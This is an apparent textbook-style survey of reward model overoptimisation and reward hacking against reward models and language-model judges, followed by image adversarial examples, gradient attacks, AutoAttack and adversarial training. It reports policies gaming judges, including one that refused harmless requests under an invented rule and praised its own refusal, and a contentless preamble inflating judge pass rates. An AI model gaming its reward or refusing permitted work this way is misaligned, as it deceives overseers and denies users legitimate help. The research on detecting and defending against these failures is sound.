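Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also starts to fall at a much higher divergence. The same divergence therefore doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure in both methods. In best-of-n, divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from an already altered policy.

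Divergence also counts changes unrelated to the score, such as selecting patients by surname, while a small change that exploits a weakness in the reward model can raise the reward a lot. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

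A divergence budget, a cap on how far the policy may move, has to be set separately for each method. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven different penalties for divergence, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as the budget grew. With loose budgets, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

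Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than its exact formula.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold score grows like

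√min(log M, K)

They derive it from a simplified model with a large stock of possible answers. Each answer's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first of the proof's two bounds on the gain starts from the initial policy, which chooses answers without regard to reward, so the reward of its choice is a normal draw with standard deviation σ. If the new policy's KL divergence from the initial one is K nats, a standard inequality limits the gain in average reward to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

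The second bound comes from counting the answers that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. No method can do better than picking the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, and the highest of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

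Aouad and colleagues also show that the growth rate is achievable. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers and so rank them completely. Choosing by that ranking achieves this rate up to a constant factor. They conclude that the budget K should be about log(pM), since a smaller one wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The theory limits how much optimisation can raise the gold reward but does not explain why the gold reward falls. The proof assumes the proxy is the posterior mean of the gold reward, and optimising a correct posterior mean never lowers the expected gold reward. The model also treats rewards as independent, so a label on one answer gives no information about a similar one. Real reward models are useful because they generalise between similar answers, which p represents only crudely.

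The evidence for the formula therefore comes mainly from experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for a fit in M.

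But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. When the labels were clean, √log M fitted the two larger proxies better. The two forms are hard to separate because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range it is nearly a straight line in log M.

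Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, doubling √log M would take a trillion comparisons, and doubling log M would take a million. The experiments tested only selection and reweighting of existing answers. It is still unknown whether the formula holds for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or for human labels.

### Stopping early and staying close

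One remedy is to stop near the peak, which works if someone can measure the gold score, for example by asking people to judge a few hundred answers at intervals. A developer could also measure the gold score at several small values of n, estimate α and β, and calculate where the peak should be. The successful test up to n = 60,000 supports this method for best-of-n, but only in one experimental set-up. The proxy score alone can't be used to locate the peak, because it rises on both sides.

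A divergence penalty is meant to have a similar effect automatically. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did little more than stop training early. At the same divergence, policies trained with different penalties had the same gold score, but the penalised ones had higher proxy scores, so the proxy overstated their gold scores by more. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

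The penalty also discourages all movement by the policy equally. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move when the improvement is real. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimisation of a single reward model noticeably reduced the final gold score.

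### Ensembles and their shared mistakes

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model should score poorly on the others. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose three reward models score one answer 2.0, 2.1 and 4.9, and another 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The mean favours the first answer, 3.0 to 2.5, because of one very high score. The minimum favours the second, 2.4 to 2.0, and so does the mean minus half the variance, 2.5 to 2.1. The last two rules are pessimistic, in that they count disagreement against an answer.

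Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, they saw no overoptimisation under either pessimistic rule, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a divergence penalty of 0.01 removed the rest with almost no loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2.

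Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on human comparisons, starting from five separately pretrained networks and fine-tuning each one five times. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text, and fine-tuning is the short second stage on comparisons. The 25 models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

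Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs were the most robust. In one summarisation task, the best of 64 summaries beat the initial policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with one that didn't. Pretraining several networks is expensive, however, and most developers start from one. (To combine scores at all, Eisenstein and colleagues first had to alter the training loss. A Bradley–Terry reward model can add any constant to all its rewards for a prompt without changing a prediction, so the minimum of several models' raw scores is meaningless.)

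Reinforcement learning against the best ensembles still produced strange answers. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness training data were lists, compared with around half of the policy's answers. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since fewer claims meant fewer errors. All five members of each ensemble scored these changes highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

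*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the limit of ensembles by proving that as an ensemble grows, its independent errors cancel and the optimised policy approaches the one that the average reward model favours. If that average is biased, the policy will be too. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a case in which all the language models used as judges rated a certain kind of correct answer as doubtful. The trained model learned to refuse such questions even though it had the knowledge to answer them, and using a jury of judges did not help.

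Disagreement between reward models is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for a policy's normal answers and −0.70 for answers built to make the reward models disagree. A penalty on disagreement therefore catches extreme cases but adds noise elsewhere. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model itself to score cautiously, aiming to make a divergence penalty unnecessary.

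### Fresh labels and adversarial examples

Overoptimisation happens partly because the policy moves while the reward model stays where it was. Developers can pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's current answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total gain is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

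The last term is the benefit of the fresh labels. It grows with log k, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. The calculation must also fail when k is very large, because the formula does not hold for very short distances. Fresh labels leave the α term unchanged, so they don't remove the ordinary shrinkage caused by noise.

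Adversarial training concentrates on the reward model's mistakes, whereas most fresh labels go to answers it already scores correctly. Bukharin and colleagues trained a separate policy to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored as low as possible. The policy succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful answers had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

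They then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above one of these answers, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Hacking still appeared during reinforcement learning against the new reward model, but only after three times as many steps. Nobody labelled the new pairs, so the method relies on the second reward model being right when the two models disagree strongly.

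Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on typing errors, word swaps, inserted sentences and small shifts in the network's internal representation of words. Training on one kind of attack often left the models vulnerable to the others, while training on a combination protected more broadly and reduced reward hacking in later reinforcement learning.

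Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second classifier, the auditor, to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity. They lower the reward of any answer the auditor flags. But the auditor's output is also a learned score, so a policy trained against the combined reward is under pressure to find the auditor's errors too.

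### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model instead of a reward model to grade answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this on school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Wang trained small policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters for at least 150 steps against judges that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller policy on 200 new problems.

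| Judge (parameters) | Correct answers, before → after | Answers the judge accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

None of the twelve pairings of policy and judge improved average accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. Accuracy did not clearly rise before it fell, unlike in the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. The judges accepted some wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common. When the reward was based on the true answers, the larger policy improved by about five points, so for that policy the problem was the judge. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even with that reward.

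Judges with a higher AUC before training were fooled less, but none kept its original error rate. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers. At that threshold, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training. A false positive rate measured on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to the rate on answers produced after training against the judge.

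This can happen without any change to the policy's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote a model's instructions to raise its scores from a judge. The program added a fixed preamble to every explanation, full of terms the judge scored highly. The preamble had no content, yet the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The judge's instructions had a similar problem. Their developers had tuned them on 15 sets of files until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full collection of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

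Judges that reason before scoring seemed at first to solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a 120-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning reached nearly the top mark from those judges, but their gold scores eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, and a divergence penalty did not prevent it. Policies trained against reasoning judges, which had also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, kept improving on the gold score.

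Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict this difference. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained without the gold judge's reasoning had an agreement score of 86.0 out of 100, and the policies trained against it collapsed. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on that reasoning scored 85.9, and its policies did well.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers of a successful policy. It refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, invented a rule that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high marks. The small judge had probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so the same answers could score well with both. On a public benchmark with a different judge, the policy's creative writing beat that of a much stronger commercial model about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues rewrote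 the gold judge's instructions several times to warn about the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

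## How small directed changes raise a score

The molecule-design programs and language models above raised a learned score by changing whole compounds and whole answers. A change too small to notice can raise an image classifier's score. For example, slightly adjusting every pixel in a photograph of a dog, each in the right direction, can raise its "cat" score from low to near-certain. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

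### Many small changes add up

In a linear classifier, the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The logit rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes the same way. The total rise is

Δz = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

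A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 8/255 (eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale), the logit rises by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255 = 4.8, which raises a score from 0.12 to 0.94.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 8/255, about half the changes raise the logit and half lower it. The total change in the logit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 × 8/255 × √3,072 = 0.09, and an increase of that size moves the score from 0.12 to 0.13. The directed change is larger by a factor of 55, the square root of the number of inputs. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs, the factor would be 388.

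Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks are vulnerable to small directed changes mainly because they behave too linearly. They also trained a network on digits with random noise added. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

### Following the gradient

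A neural network is not linear, but close to a given image it may behave almost as if it were, with its gradient in the role of the weights. The gradient states how quickly the loss changes with each input. Software computes it in one backward pass through the network, as in training, except that the weights now stay fixed and the pixels vary. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

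x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the image x through the network, computes the log loss L for the correct label y, and finds the gradient of L with respect to every pixel. The attacker then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of its gradient. If the network were exactly linear, no other change of at most ε per pixel would raise the loss more. To raise the score of a chosen class instead, the attacker computes the gradient with that class as the label and moves each pixel in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss for that class.

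On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can see a change of this size, but the digits stay legible. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% on the altered ones.

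Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid brightness range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Without the projection, seven such steps could move a pixel by 14/255, which exceeds ε. They started each search at a random point within the permitted range. An attacker can also restart several times and keep the most damaging result.

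The extra steps help because the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images to make it resistant. It classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

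### Attacking without the gradient

An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can still search for inputs that change its score, as long as they can see the scores. They make a small random change to an input, keep it if the score moves in the desired direction, undo it if not, and repeat. This takes many queries, but it can work even when the gradient is missing or useless.

The attacker may not even need the scores, because an image altered to fool one network can often fool another trained separately. This is called transfer, and it is usually weaker than a direct attack. When Mądry and colleagues computed the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of their resistant network, the original's accuracy fell to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% under the direct attack. Examples computed on a copy trained only on ordinary photographs lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 86.0%.

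### Competing explanations

The linear explanation fits the success of a one-step attack, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that engineers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, so on a strict reading of the hypothesis, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this more directly and reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the attack's direction than in a random direction. These results rule out the strict reading but not a looser one, since the score can rise at a fairly steady rate along a path that crosses many regions.

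Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if this stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image:

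E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. If photographs contain patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice, a network will learn them, and an attacker can reverse them without visibly changing the picture.

Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly until a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class, so a photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they had picked the new classes at random, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training.

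In a harder version, a fixed rule relabelled every dog as a cat, and did the same kind of swap for the other classes. The visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, yet accuracy was still 43.7%, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar faint patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred examples.

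Some adversarial examples do not exploit predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built such examples, and that a new network trained on them could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the faint patterns are useful features at all.

Another explanation is that, in many dimensions, a classifier's ordinary errors can lie close to typical inputs even when those errors are rare. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random points. But a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest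 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They proved that this closeness follows from any small error rate, whatever the classifier. The errors stay furthest from typical points if they all lie in one cap of the sphere. In high dimensions nearly all the surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the surface must reach almost that far. With a share μ of errors in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

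Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of about one in 600,000.

Real photographs do not lie on spheres. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, therefore took a photograph, added random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input, and measured the share μ of noisy copies that a network misclassified. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error to the clean photograph lies at a distance of

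d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, the predicted distance d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy with 3,072 inputs lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 away, so a rare error at that distance implies another more than 20 times closer. PGD searches on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks (ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs) mostly found adversarial examples near the distance predicted from the networks' mistakes in noise. The formula doesn't explain why a network makes those mistakes, but one reason could be that it relies on faint predictive patterns.

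Two accounts from 2025 attribute the effect of small directed changes to the way networks store information. A network usually represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions that represent those concepts cannot all be at right angles. If the directions for "wheel" and "fur" overlap by 0.2, raising "wheel" by 5 units also raises "fur" by 1. An attacker can add up many such overlaps, just as the linear attack adds up small changes to many pixels. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in artificial settings that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

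In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that changing superposition in small models changed their robustness, and that training them for robustness changed their superposition. In ResNet18, a full image network, they report only the second effect, which leaves open whether superposition causes much of the vulnerability in networks of practical size.

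Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the region of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with a score above 0.9. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the score passed 0.9, and estimated in how many directions the samples varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, so a small change to a dog image can move it into the "cat" region.

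Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had confident regions that had fewer dimensions and lay further from random starting points. Even the most robust network's region had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and the sampling method may contribute to it. If the confident region lies close to every starting point, the samples will still be spread out much like the starting noise, so the number of dimensions and the distance may partly measure the same thing. Salvatore and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

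### Robustness that hides the errors

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. Any measured value is an upper bound, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Many published defences only made these examples harder to find, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can often still find them.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such testing cannot be fully automated.

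Very high scores can themselves be an obstacle. For a two-class network and an image with y = 1, the gradient of the log loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − s) · ∇ₓz

The gradient includes the factor 1 − s, where s is the score. This factor is 0.12 at a logit of 2 and 0.00005 at a logit of 10. PGD still works when the gradient is small, because it uses only the signs. But at large enough logits the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no sign to follow and can miss adversarial examples that exist.

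Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.3% of untouched photographs correctly and still got 79.7% right under an improved version of PGD that used the log loss. Other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.2%. Almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, known as temperature scaling, left every decision unchanged but made ordinary PGD much more effective.

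Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same problem in text classifiers. They trained a language model to label film reviews as positive or negative and attacked it by replacing words or changing letters. Such attacks try a change, measure how much the score moves, and build on the most promising changes. If the scores are all close to 1 or all close to 0.5, the differences are too small to guide the search.

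Raina and colleagues first created these conditions on purpose. A very low temperature raised the network's average confidence from 97% to 99.98%, and a very high one lowered it to 50.00007%. They then let the attacker choose a new temperature, use the rescaled copy to search for adversarial reviews, and try them on the original network. The table shows accuracy under one of the word-replacement attacks.

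| Classifier | No attack | Attack | Attack after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 89.0% | 20.4% | – |
| Made overconfident | 89.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Made underconfident | 89.0% | 25.2% | 20.9% |
| Trained with DDi, a robust training method | 87.9% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| Trained with PGD and normalised gradients | 88.6% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

The last two networks became overconfident by accident, because their training rescaled every gradient to a standard length. Without rescaling, a tester would have concluded that these training methods tripled accuracy under attack, when the real gains were about three and five percentage points.

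For overconfident networks, the attacker only needed ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered reviews. This failed for the underconfident network, whose accuracy under attack was 27.6% after the fit. Raina and colleagues instead had to search for the temperature that made an attack most effective, which takes many more queries. They recommend rescaling in every robustness test.

Testing on images with random noise is an extra way to check whether a defence works, and it takes little compute. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, including image compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy in noise. According to the formula for the nearest error, a real defence usually should improve it. There are exceptions, such as a digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues that resisted small changes better but was no more accurate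 in noise.

### AutoAttack

Researchers used to choose the attacks and settings for testing their own defences, so a weak test could make a defence look strong. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with large steps of 2ε, which explore the permitted range, and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and return to the best image so far. One of the two uses the log loss. The other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic form, with z_y as the logit of the correct class, it is

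−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Suppose the logits are 8, 5 and 2 and the first class is correct. The loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the top score from 0.95 to almost exactly 1 but leaves the loss at −0.5, so its gradient still gives a direction of attack when confidence is extreme. The formula needs at least three classes. With two, a tester can follow the gradient of the logit itself, which doesn't contain the vanishing factor 1 − s.

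The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Using several attacks matters because each one fails badly on some networks. On one CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was 89.5% under PGD with the log loss but 0% under the version with the scale-free loss.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The robust accuracy of one digit classifier fell from a reported 64% to zero. That of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own network.

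Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It makes results comparable and catches common mistakes, but a defence can still happen to block all four of its attacks, so one that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

### What a fixed perturbation size leaves out

Most of these tests allow changes only up to a fixed size, such as 8/255 per input, and a classifier can fail on changes slightly larger than that. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. Proofs that cover every change within a given distance, called a certified radius, remove the doubt about missed attacks, but they also apply only up to a chosen size.

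Other changes can matter more in practice than small directed ones. In tests by Ford and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small changes correctly classified only 55% of pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with 86% for an ordinary network. The trained network would have scored higher than the ordinary one in a test of small directed changes at 8/255.

The size limit is also used in place of judging whether the true property has changed. This is usually safe for photographs with a limit of 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. With a limit above 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could recover the answer. Text has no comparable safe limit, because adding the word "not" can change whether anyone in a story was hurt.

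Robust accuracy also counts only changes in the predicted class. In the linear example, the same rise of 4.8 in the logit raises a score from 0.90 to 0.999. This doesn't count as a failure because the predicted class stays the same, but the score now exceeds a threshold of 0.99. Someone who relies on very high scores should therefore count how many non-cases an attack can push above the threshold they use.

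Finally, a search for high scores may not limit the size of the change to the input. An attacker who starts from random noise can produce images that nobody would recognise but a classifier scores near 1. Passing a test at 8/255 is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle inputs so far from the original data.

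## Training a classifier on attacks against it

One defence against adversarial examples, called adversarial training, is to find them before an attacker does and train the classifier to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues trained their resistant CIFAR-10 network this way, and it kept most of its measured robustness when tested with AutoAttack.

### An attack inside every training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss:

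min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and δ for any permitted change to the input, such as a change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. The inner step searches for the change that raises the loss most under the current weights. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. The outer step keeps the attacked images and their original labels fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The attack then starts again on the next batch of images, using the new weights, because a network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to handle those and still fail on new ones.

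Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten attack steps per training image, which they say makes a training step take nine times as much compute as usual. Their loss also included a term for unaltered images, to balance accuracy on those with accuracy on attacked images.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which shows what adversarial training changes. Write the label y as +1 or −1, so that y·z is positive when the classifier is right. The worst permitted change lowers y·z by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose input i averages μᵢ above some midpoint in one class and μᵢ below it in the other. At best, that input then contributes

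|wᵢ| · (|μᵢ| − ε)

to the average worst-case value of y·z. If |μᵢ| is smaller than ε, the contribution is negative, and training will push the weight to zero as long as the inputs vary independently.

Training a classifier on attacks against it can greatly reduce its accuracy on unattacked inputs. Suppose a classifier receives 3,072 input values, each averaging +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.25. Each value is almost useless alone, but their sum identifies the class with about one error in 200,000. An attacker who can change every value by 8/255, or 0.031, can push all the averages past the midpoint and reduce accuracy to below 1%. A robust classifier has to ignore these values, so it loses their information even on pictures that nobody has attacked. They correspond to the faint but predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues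 found in photographs.

### How robust the best classifiers are

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if somebody has reported one. The table gives figures from May 2026. The permitted change is 8/255 for the two CIFAR benchmarks and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
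| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. The best model from 2019 classifies 59.5% of images correctly under attack, and the best from 2021 classifies 66.6% correctly. The current leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues, dates from 2024. In July 2026, Bunzel found no newer model on any of the four leaderboards he examined (*VanillaBench*, 2026).

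The ordinary networks in the table are much smaller than the robust ones, so the table understates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary models of exactly the same design. On average, the robust ones were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, and the most robust one makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on them. Combining a robust and an ordinary network helps somewhat. One such pair on the leaderboard reaches 95.2% accuracy without attack and 69.7% under attack.

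Adversarial training also lowers the scores. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically give scores of 60% to 70% to the CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. Since the robust networks are right far more than 70% of the time, they are underconfident on familiar data. A threshold of 0.9 chosen for an ordinary network would reject most of their correct answers.

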